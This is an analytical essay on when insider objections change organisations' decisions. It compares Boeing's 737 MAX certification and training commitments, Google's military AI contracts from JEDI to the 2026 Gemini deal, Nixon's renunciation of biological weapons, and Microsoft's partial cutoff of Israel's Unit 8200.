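In December 2011, before applying to have the 737 MAX certified, Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each one it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous 737. Unlike the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters, which NASA's managers could waive because it was their own rule, this was a promise to a customer, and Boeing could not waive it.

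Two of the new airliners later crashed, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The main source on what Boeing's staff had said beforehand is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails and contract terms reproduced in the report are firmer evidence than its judgements about motives.

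### What Boeing had promised, and when

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15%. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that Boeing would probably build an all-new aircraft rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring, according to the New York Times, the head of American Airlines warned Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing then decided to put new engines on the 737. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

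| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| July 2011 | American Airlines pledges to buy 100 of the re-engined aircraft |
| August 2011 | Boeing launches the aircraft with commitments for 496 from five airlines |
| December 2011 | Southwest signs its contract, including the $1 million term |
| January 2012 | Boeing applies to the FAA for certification |
| July 2014 | Boeing announces that current 737 pilots will not need a simulator course |
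| August 2016 | The FAA provisionally agrees to training without a simulator |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft |

The July 2014 announcement came two years before the FAA decided whether pilots would need simulator training, and while the FAA was still challenging Boeing's assumption that they would not. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". Pilots would instead take a computer course, which the FAA eventually estimated would take about two hours.

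By January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million in rebates. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit at $12–15 million per aircraft, so the rebate of $1 million per aircraft would have taken only about 7 or 8% of it. But cheap training was a selling point for other airlines too, and by the time of certification Boeing had more than 3,600 orders from 83 customers.

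### The software involved in the crashes

The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, the software pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. Most pilots did not know the software existed, because Boeing had the FAA's permission to leave it out of their manual.

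### A second source of airspeed

An airliner normally calculates its airspeed from the pressure of air entering small tubes near its nose. If the tubes fail, "synthetic airspeed" estimates the speed from other data, including satellite positioning, wind and the angle of attack. Boeing's 787 already had this feature.

In February 2013 a Boeing employee wrote to one of the 737's technical pilots that adding synthetic airspeed to the MAX would be a challenge. The pilot replied that making it standard would change an emergency checklist that crews must memorize, and would "likely jeopardize the Program directive" on training. In March 2014 an internal Boeing document nevertheless recommended adding synthetic airspeed to both the MAX and the previous 737 at the next suitable software update. It was one of eight proposed changes meant to prevent losses of control, which had killed 1,493 people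 aboard Boeing aircraft between 2002 and 2011.

An engineer later alleged in an internal complaint that staff had raised the idea with managers three times, and that the managers rejected it because of its cost and possible effect on training. According to the Seattle Times, which obtained the complaint, Teal made the final decision. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme from 2013, said he learned of the proposal only from the press. The February 2013 email supports the allegation that training was a motive.

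In February 2013, the first flight was nearly three years away and certification was four years away, so the proposal came early for a design change. But it came late relative to Boeing's commitments, because the company had signed its contract with Southwest 14 months before. If the feature had led the FAA to require simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest at least $200 million, which mattered more than the cost of developing the feature.

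The contract allowed any safety feature, but the first one that made simulator training necessary would trigger a large rebate, and further features would not increase it. Suppose the rebate costs 400, and three features that would each trigger it are worth 200 apiece. A manager who considers them one at a time will reject all three, because each is worth less than the rebate. Adopted together, they would be worth 600 and still cost 400. An engineer in that position may do better to argue for accepting simulator training, and all the features it would allow, than to argue for one feature.

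The technical pilot's warning was about synthetic airspeed as a standard feature, so Boeing could also have sold it as an option. That might not have protected many passengers. Over 80% of MAX aircraft flew without another option, a display of the angle of attack, and neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines had bought it.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed. The Ethiopian crew diagnosed the problem correctly without it and still lost control. An airspeed estimate would not have switched MCAS off in either crash.

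### Doubts about the software

Boeing had evidence of a problem with MCAS within a year of the Southwest contract. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, and Boeing replied that the rules did not require it to.

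The training promise also gave Boeing a reason to keep the FAA's attention off MCAS. In June 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who checks designs on the FAA's behalf, agreed to this. A penalty that depends on a regulator's decision gives a company a financial reason to avoid explaining a safety feature, as well as to avoid adding one.

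In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single sensor. In March 2016 Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. After a test flight that June, an authorized representative raised the danger of faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, especially test pilots, discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. Something close to this happened in both crashes.

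The objectors asked about a danger, but none of them demanded in the emails that Boeing change the design, so colleagues could easily settle their questions with a reassuring answer. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. This account protects him, but if it is true, the manager who could have ordered a change never heard the objection. The authorized representative also did not pass the concerns of 2016 to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

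The fix itself would probably have been cheap. The aircraft already had a second sensor, so comparing the two required new software and more testing but no new parts. The larger risk was to the schedule and to the FAA's training decision, which was about two months away when the engineers raised their doubts in June 2016.

The case that acting on these objections could have prevented the crashes is much stronger than the case for synthetic airspeed. False readings from a single sensor on each flight set off MCAS. The Lion Air sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, and under Boeing's manual, a difference of more than 10 degrees between the two sensors warranted a warning. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. If Boeing had made those changes from the start, neither accident would probably have happened as it did.

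In August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, Boeing found that the alert for disagreeing sensors described in the manual did not work on aircraft without the optional display. It put off the repair until 2020. In October 2017 an employee wrote, "I still think we need a bulletin" to tell pilots what they might be missing. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it.

A notice would have cost almost nothing to send, but it would have revealed that Boeing was delivering aircraft that did not match their approved design. Boeing's reviewers had concluded that the fault did not affect safety, and an FAA board reached the same view in February 2019. Indonesian investigators thought that the missing alert had deprived the Lion Air crew of useful information. Telling pilots that the alert did not work would not have fixed it, so the notice alone would probably not have saved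 the flight.

### Ed Pierson's request to stop the production line

By 2018 Boeing was trying to raise output at its factory in Renton, Washington, from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Parts were arriving late, so staff did jobs out of order, and unfinished aircraft piled up outside. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory and a former naval squadron commander, was worried that exhausted workers would make mistakes. He had no role in the design and did not know about the trouble with MCAS.

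On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, bypassing several levels of management. He reported 38 unfinished aircraft outside the factory and wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". He asked Campbell to shut down the line until staff had safely finished those aircraft. Campbell answered the next morning that quality came before schedule, but did not mention a shutdown.

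The two men met on 18 July. Pierson later told Congress that Campbell had said, "We can't do that. I can't do that" (*Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, 2019). When Pierson pointed out that the military had stopped operations over lesser safety concerns, Campbell replied that the military "isn't a profit-making organization". The quotations come from Pierson's memory, but he emailed Campbell the next day to record a promise to analyse whether the conditions had created risks that customers should know about. Pierson retired on 1 August and said that, as far as he knew, Boeing never acted on his recommendations. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later testified that the company had looked into Pierson's concerns and added quality checks.

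Stopping the line would have been expensive. The committee estimated profits at $624–780 million a month at the peak rate of production. A pause would have only postponed most of this income, since the airlines would still have wanted their aircraft, but suppliers and customers would have had to wait too. When groups of workers asked for a pause around the same time, managers gave these reasons and the share price for not pausing, according to the Seattle Times. Pierson objected after Boeing had already promised investors higher output and sold aircraft it had not yet built.

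Good evidence shows that the factory was in trouble. The Seattle Times reported that it was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule in early September, and Boeing brought back some 600 retired employees to help. The evidence that this contributed to the crashes is weak. The sensor that gave MCAS false readings on the Lion Air flight was a used part, not one from the production line. A Florida workshop had rebuilt it, and a mechanic fitted it in Indonesia the day before the crash.

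Pierson pointed out that the sensor that had been replaced was also faulty, although the aircraft was only months old. He suggested that the Ethiopian aircraft might have had a similar defect. US accident investigators told him that his concerns fell outside their role, so they did not test the idea. Boeing told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that a link between production problems and the crashes was "completely unfounded". Even if factory mistakes played some part, halting production would have left MCAS unchanged, so a halt, even if justified, might not have prevented either accident.

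### The contract or the wish behind it

The Southwest term does not fully explain what followed, because Boeing also resisted simulator training where that term did not apply. In 2017, some foreign airlines asked about simulator sessions for their own pilots. Boeing's chief technical pilot opposed the sessions and talked one airline out of the idea. Southwest's rebate depended on an FAA requirement, so voluntary training elsewhere would not have triggered it, although such training might have made regulators wonder whether pilots needed it. As with Macmillan and Concorde, the same determination may have led to both the commitment and the refusals.

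The contract still changed what an objector had to overcome. After December 2011, a manager who accepted simulator training would give up a sales advantage, as before, and also leave Boeing owing a customer a known sum. An earlier objector would have had to challenge the rebate itself in the autumn of 2011, when nobody could yet name the features it would discourage. A narrower request, such as an exemption for training that resulted from a safety improvement, might have been easier to grant.

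By early 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. The $400 million rebate to Southwest would have been about 2% of that. Leaving aside the deaths and the other costs of simulator training, paying the full rebate would have been worthwhile if it had cut the chance of such a disaster by slightly more than two percentage points. In January 2020, with the MAX grounded worldwide, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

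## Google's defense contracts, 2018 to 2026

Boeing's staff raised most of their doubts about the 737 MAX after the company had signed its contract with Southwest, so there are few early objections to compare with late ones. Google's employees have objected to military work at almost every stage, from before a bid to years after a contract was signed. These cases all involve the same company, which makes them easier to compare, although Google changed a good deal between 2018 and 2026.

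### Before a bid

In 2018 the US Department of Defense wanted one company to provide much of its cloud computing. The contract, called the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), was worth up to $10 billion and could last a decade. On 8 October Google announced it would not bid. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said this was because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and because parts of the contract went beyond its government certifications.

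Google had published those principles in June, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company agreed to let the contract expire. The principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The employees objected to Maven after Google had signed the contract, but their protest led to a rule that the company could apply to JEDI before bidding.

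The missing certifications might have been enough to keep Google out anyway. According to Firstpost, Google was approved to handle government data at the "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. The Pentagon also planned to choose a single winner, and SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that most observers expected it to be Amazon. A company that expects to lose gives up little by withdrawing, and it looks better if it cites its principles as the reason.

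Staff may also have contributed to the certification problem. Early in 2018 nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reported that a top executive, Urs Hölzle, then told them the company would postpone the feature, though another person said the group had only managed to reduce the feature's scope. Bloomberg wrote in June, four months before the withdrawal, that without such features Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI.

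The air gap objection was early and narrow, and it seems to have delayed or changed the feature. The objection's link to JEDI is an inference, because the feature was not technically difficult and Google could have found other engineers to build it.

### During a competition

In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop drone swarms that commanders could direct by voice. Its proposal was among those selected, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government it was dropping out. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a reprint of Bloomberg's article, reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said Google wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the review.

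If the reviewers advised Google to withdraw, an insider objection stopped the company's participation before it had won anything or signed a contract. But the records Bloomberg saw show only that the review came before the decision. There is even less evidence that wider staff opinion mattered. It isn't clear how many employees knew about the entry, and several of those working on it were disappointed by the withdrawal.

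### Two months of objections to the Gemini deal

The Pentagon also wanted to use Gemini, Google's main AI model, for classified work. On 9 January 2026 it gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic, a rival developer, refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and then did so.

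Around the same time, some Google employees learned about their company's talks from the press. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a campaign within Google's AI laboratory against the deal. On 26 February, 60 days before Google signed, Turner wrote to colleagues about reports that the company was "close" to allowing all lawful uses of Gemini for classified purposes. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

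On 10 March a senior Pentagon official mentioned the talks in an interview for Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). Throughout March, senior managers assured Turner that the company would not sign such a deal. Turner disagreed and drafted a 25-page alternative that proposed contract terms and a review body. In April Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked that two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred Turner to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but said a response would take months.

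On 16 April, Reuters reported in the Bangor Daily News (2026) on talks about "all lawful uses" and a proposal by Google to prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. On 27 April, about 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked him to refuse all classified work because Google would be unable to see how the Pentagon used its models on networks cut off from the internet.

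Google signed that day at 4 p.m., according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), which gives no time zone. Bloomberg had published its story about the letter, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), at 12:10 p.m. in Washington. Pichai therefore had less than four hours between that story and the signing if 4 p.m. was Washington time, or less than seven if it was California time. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* dates the signing to the day after the letter, perhaps because Google confirmed the deal on the Tuesday.

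The letter probably arrived after the terms were settled. The contract says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, thought this wording did not bind the Pentagon. The contract gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions, and Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

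The February objections came much earlier, but they also failed. They may still have been late, because Turner was asking Google not to extend a relationship that had already begun. The April deal amended an existing contract, and The Decoder reports that a spokesperson called it an extension of a November 2025 agreement. When Turner wrote to colleagues, Gemini was already running on a Pentagon platform for unclassified work, reportedly with permission for all lawful purposes.

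The campaign had some effect on the Pentagon. In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, after Turner approached him about it. According to a New York Times report quoted by Turner, the brief added to some officials' worries about relying on Google, which had already dropped one military contract after a protest. Turner thinks this may have made the Pentagon more hesitant. But the deal still went ahead, and its final terms contain no binding concession to the objectors.

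### After signature

Protests continued after Google signed the Gemini deal. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the letter eventually had about 1,000 signatures and that Google wrote in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. In May, union members at DeepMind's London office voted to seek recognition for their union. Their demands included an end to military use of Google's AI by the United States and Israel, an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

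Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had signed the letter, stopped working the day after Google announced the deal and resigned in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that her public criticism helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. The reversal may help later objectors speak, but it does not change the contract.

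Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to provide cloud services to Israel. Breese reports that the contract barred the companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said that the work is not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence.

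The Nimbus contract's ban on withdrawing services made the objectors' task harder than the contract's size suggests. Even if Google had agreed with them that one part of the Israeli government should lose access, it could not have cut off that part without breaking the contract. Not every supplier to Israel faced this obstacle, since Microsoft was able to withdraw some services from an Israeli military unit in 2025. Objectors to Nimbus might have done better to oppose the ban before Google signed, as with Boeing's rebate to Southwest, but they would have needed to know about it.

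In 2024 Google fired over two dozen employees who had protested against Nimbus, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Some had held sit-ins at its offices, and Google said they had disrupted colleagues' work. The firings probably made other employees more cautious, though they don't show that Google would have fired someone for signing a letter. A third of those who signed the April 2026 letter asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

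### Timing and its rivals

Google avoided two projects before it was bound by a contract, and went ahead with two others that staff opposed during talks or after the contract was signed.

| Project | When staff or reviewers raised concerns | Value | Google's explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEDI | Before a bid | Up to $10 billion | AI principles and missing certifications | No bid |
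| Drone swarms | During the contest | Part of a $100 million prize | Lack of "resourcing" | Google withdrew |
| Classified Gemini use | During talks, and hours before signature | Reportedly up to $200 million | "A responsible approach" to national security | Google signed |
| Project Nimbus | After signature | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Not aimed at sensitive military work | Contract continued |

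This pattern fits the claim that early objections work better, but Maven is an exception because Google gave it up after signing. The four projects also differ in ways other than timing.

Contract size does little to explain which contracts Google pursued. Google withdrew from the competition for the largest, the $10 billion JEDI contract, but signed a Gemini deal reportedly worth up to $200 million. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* takes that figure from Reuters' reporting on such deals with AI laboratories. Google might not have won JEDI, but even a 2% chance would have made the bid worth $200 million in expected revenue. Size could explain the difference only if Google thought its chance was even smaller, or if it saw the Gemini deal as a way into much larger contracts later.

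The drone contest suggests that a quiet review may work better than a public letter, because a company can withdraw without appearing to give in to its staff. But Turner's private proposal to Hassabis failed, and Google withdrew from JEDI after a public protest over Maven. The formal standing of an objection may matter more than whether it is private. The drone project went through an ethics review, while Turner had to ask busy managers to read a document they had no obligation to consider.

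Employees also had less bargaining power in 2026. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had made it harder to organize. About 4,000 people signed the Maven petition, which Bloomberg put at roughly 5% of full-time staff. The 600 signatures in 2026 would have been less than 1% even if Google had not grown since then. Turner thought a few people who were hard to replace had more influence than hundreds of signatures, and hoped Dean would threaten to resign. Dean had left by August, after Google signed the deal, but he has not publicly linked the two.

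In February 2025 Google also removed from its AI principles the promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Maven protesters had won a rule for future contracts, but the company could revise it, just as organizations can revise the targets they set to limit escalation.

Google's staff had less influence and its principles were weaker in 2026 than in 2018, which may explain why it behaved differently. But both changes had already happened by February 2026, so they don't explain why Google left the drone contest that month and then signed the Gemini deal in April.

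The kind of product may explain the difference. The drone contest was for technology designed to control weapons, and its later stages included "target-related awareness" and "launch to termination". The Gemini deal gave the Pentagon access to a general model. Turner reports that Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, and argues that Google can't answer this for a customer whose uses it will never see. Such a review is more likely to stop a project with an obvious harmful use than one with unknown uses, even if the second could do more damage.

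Government pressure may also have been decisive. Google left the drone contest about two weeks before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic became news. By April, managers had seen what could happen to a supplier that refused the Pentagon's terms. The supply chain label came with an order for the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google had many other government contracts, so it could have lost business by refusing the amendment, even though it had not yet signed it. Truman had been in a similar position over the hydrogen bomb.

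It is hard to know how much this threat influenced Google. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and according to Turner, the judge later called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Google also risked losing business to OpenAI and xAI, two other AI developers that had already accepted similar terms. But Google agreed to weaker restrictions than OpenAI, which said it had kept full control of its safety systems, so pressure to sign something doesn't fully explain why Google accepted these terms.

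The comparison supports objecting before a project has a powerful customer more than it supports simply objecting before a contract is signed. Turner started objecting two months before the signing and still failed. Reviewers of the drone project may have had an easier case to make because the project was plainly about weapons, and because Google could leave a contest without taking a service away from the Pentagon.

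### Why staff find out late

Most Google employees outside the cloud division did not know about Maven until five months after the company signed the contract. In May 2026, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still had not heard about the Gemini deal. Turner learned from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. that Google had signed that deal.

Companies usually negotiate contracts in private, and only the sales, legal and policy staff involved need to know about the talks. The people who build the product may never see a draft. If the deal is classified, managers may be unable to discuss some details. An amendment is also easier to miss than a new contract, because the company has already announced the relationship and can present the change as an extension.

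Fear of protest gives managers another reason to keep quiet. In 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, gave staff too low a figure for the value of Maven. She later wrote that she had not emailed a correction sooner because it would leak and start another "press cycle". According to the former employee who spoke to Nolan, Google responded to Maven by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Successful protests can therefore make future ones harder, because managers learn to share less and staff find out about projects later.

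This secrecy also affects any comparison of early and late objections. Managers have most reason to hide a deal when they expect opposition and intend to sign anyway, so staff will tend to object late to the deals that would have been hardest to stop at any time.

Late discovery of the talks only partly explains why employees sent their letter in April. Anyone following the news could have known about the talks two months earlier, and around 800 Google employees signed a letter in February supporting Anthropic's position, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. But news reports reach only some employees, and managers could still deny that a deal was likely. Liguori told Bloomberg that the main response to workers' concerns had been to encourage them to trust company leaders to sign good contracts. Employees who accept such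 assurances have little reason to object until a deal seems close.

The April letter also asked Google to disclose its Pentagon contracts and create a standing ethics board that included employees, as Quartz (2026) reported. Turner's more detailed proposal called for a seven-member body to advise on contracts, with two seats for the cloud division and a ten-day limit on any delay. Executives could overrule the body, but the company would have to tell its AI staff when they did so in a yearly report.

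Under that plan, the reviewers would see a contract before Google signed it, without relying on leaks, and executives could not accuse them of holding up a deal for months. The yearly report would reach most staff after the contract was in force, so it would mainly discourage executives from overruling the reviewers. Even with earlier notice, no one would know how the Pentagon planned to use Gemini on classified networks, and Google might never receive evidence of harm. The reviewers would therefore have to object to the terms themselves, such as permission for any lawful use.

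## Late objections that succeeded, and the case for waiting

An objector who waits may get the kind of evidence Google's staff lacked when they opposed the Gemini contract, or may find a new leader in charge who has no attachment to the project. The US government gave up biological weapons after 25 years of work on them. Microsoft cut off part of an Israeli spy agency's cloud service about three years after the agency reportedly began storing phone calls there. Both cases count against the claim that early objections work better.

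### Nixon's review of biological weapons

During the Second World War, the United States began developing weapons that spread disease. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" when President Richard Nixon ended it.

Nixon took office in January 1969. That spring his Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, recommended an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, urged Nixon to approve one, according to documents listed in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The order went out on 28 May. On 25 November Nixon announced that the country would renounce biological weapons. It destroyed its stock over the next three years but continued research on defences. In *National Security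 Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger told the CIA to keep watching other countries' capabilities.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had opposed these weapons for years. Under the previous president, Lyndon Johnson, he helped gather signatures from more than 5,000 scientists on a petition against them, but the programme continued. In 1969 he had a better way to press his case, because Kissinger was a former Harvard colleague. The two ran into each other at an airport, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, reports that Meselson then gave Kissinger studies on the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness. He argued that a country with nuclear weapons had little to gain from developing a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

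The President's Science Advisory Committee also recommended ending the offensive programme, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability.

### Why the programme could end

A change of president clearly helped, since Meselson had made little progress under Johnson. But new leaders don't always manage to stop projects they inherit. New British governments, for example, didn't manage to stop Concorde or the aircraft carriers.

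A lot of money had already been spent on the biological weapons programme, but ending it would cost little. No foreign partner could sue, as France could have over Concorde, and no shipbuilder had been guaranteed work. Fort Detrick, the army's research centre in Maryland, later became a cancer research centre. The work was also largely complete, so nobody could argue that a little more money would finish it.

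The pressure from rivalry with the Soviet Union was also weaker. In 1949, advisers who thought existing atomic weapons were enough to deter an attack lost the argument because of fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Twenty years later, officials accepted a similar argument about biological weapons, because the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. This didn't depend on the Soviet Union showing the same restraint, and it secretly expanded its own programme in the 1970s.

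Officials also called biological weapons unpredictable. Diseases take days to act, and the wind can carry them the wrong way. But Issues in Science and Technology describes the programme as being at the height of its success, so officials' doubts were more about whether the country needed the weapons than whether they worked.

Public incidents help explain why the review took place. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve agent test, and in July 1969 the press reported a nerve agent leak that had made American personnel ill on Okinawa. According to the National Security Archive, the administration felt an urgent need to respond to growing criticism, which the Vietnam War had intensified. But both accidents involved chemical weapons, and Nixon kept most of those, renouncing only their first use. He may have answered criticism of both chemical and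 biological weapons by giving up the biological ones, which the military valued less.

### Whether Meselson was an insider

Meselson had been a consultant to the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency since 1963, so he was an insider in the US government but an outsider to the army's weapons programme. His petition was a public campaign, and his influence in 1969 depended on his friendship with Kissinger, who was in the White House. His success is therefore weak evidence of what a scientist employed at Fort Detrick could have achieved. Laird was clearly an insider, but he ran the department that owned the weapons and had far more power than most objectors.

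Meselson made his next request after a commitment that worked in his favour. The November decision left unclear whether the army could keep toxins, poisons produced by living things. He circulated a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?" in January 1970, according to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, and Nixon added toxins to the ban in February. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits the toxin decision to him alone, but the government was already reviewing the question. Nixon had also just won praise for renouncing biological weapons, and keeping toxins would have made that promise look insincere, so a public promise can make it harder to continue a project as well as to stop one.

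### Protests and a first review at Microsoft

Microsoft's case involves many more ordinary employees. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, some staff circulated a petition asking the company to call for a ceasefire. By mid-2024 they had turned to its contracts and were organizing No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service), according to AURDIP's *Microsoft faces growing unrest over role in Israel's war on Gaza*, a reprint of a Guardian article. The campaign wanted the company to end all its ties with the Israeli military.

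At least seven objectors lost their jobs before Microsoft withdrew any service. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*, reports that the company dismissed two members of the campaign in October 2024 after an unauthorized event at its headquarters. In April 2025 two employees interrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebration. The campaign told O'Brien (2025) that Microsoft had fired both, while Microsoft said that one had already resigned and had to leave five days early. That August the company dismissed four more after a sit-in and encampments, citing serious breaches of policy, according to Dawn.

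Microsoft acknowledged to the Associated Press, in an article carried by Fortune, that staff concerns and press reports had led to a review. Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 May that, after interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people or had broken its terms of service. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. At that point, the objection rated "recorded only" on the scale used here.

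### The Guardian's evidence

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls, with much of the data in the Netherlands. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, citing "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's article and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. He also thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which drew partly on sources who had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

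The objectors won only a small part of what they had asked for. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the company continued to supply the Israeli defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI translation. The campaign called the decision "an unprecedented, but insufficient, win", according to GeekWire. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that organizers were still demanding a complete break a year after the encampment.

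The decision may also have done little to stop the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a shortened version of the Guardian's report.

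### What staff pressure added to the reporting

The Guardian attributed the decision directly to its own investigation, and the campaign attributed it to "sustained pressure". Microsoft officials called the campaign's actions a distraction. Both the newspaper and the campaign had reason to claim credit, and Microsoft had reason not to reward disruption.

The timing supports the Guardian's explanation. By May 2025 Microsoft had faced more than a year of staff protest and an Associated Press report that the Israeli military was using Azure to process intelligence from mass surveillance, but it still found no violation. The August article was more specific, and Microsoft could check some of the details against its own records without opening a customer's files. The article also described a use that Microsoft's standard terms prohibited, so the company could act on the evidence by enforcing an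 existing rule, without agreeing with the campaign about the war.

The most disruptive protests came too late to have caused Microsoft's second review. The company announced the review on 15 August, police arrested 20 people on the campus on 20 August, and the sit-in at Smith's office came a week after the arrests. Those protests could still have affected what Microsoft did with the findings. Earlier protests had helped to bring about the first review, and Smith would have found it harder to dismiss the Guardian's report with thousands of employees watching.

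Staff may also have given the reporters evidence. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) mentions leaked Microsoft documents that referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though who leaked them is unknown.

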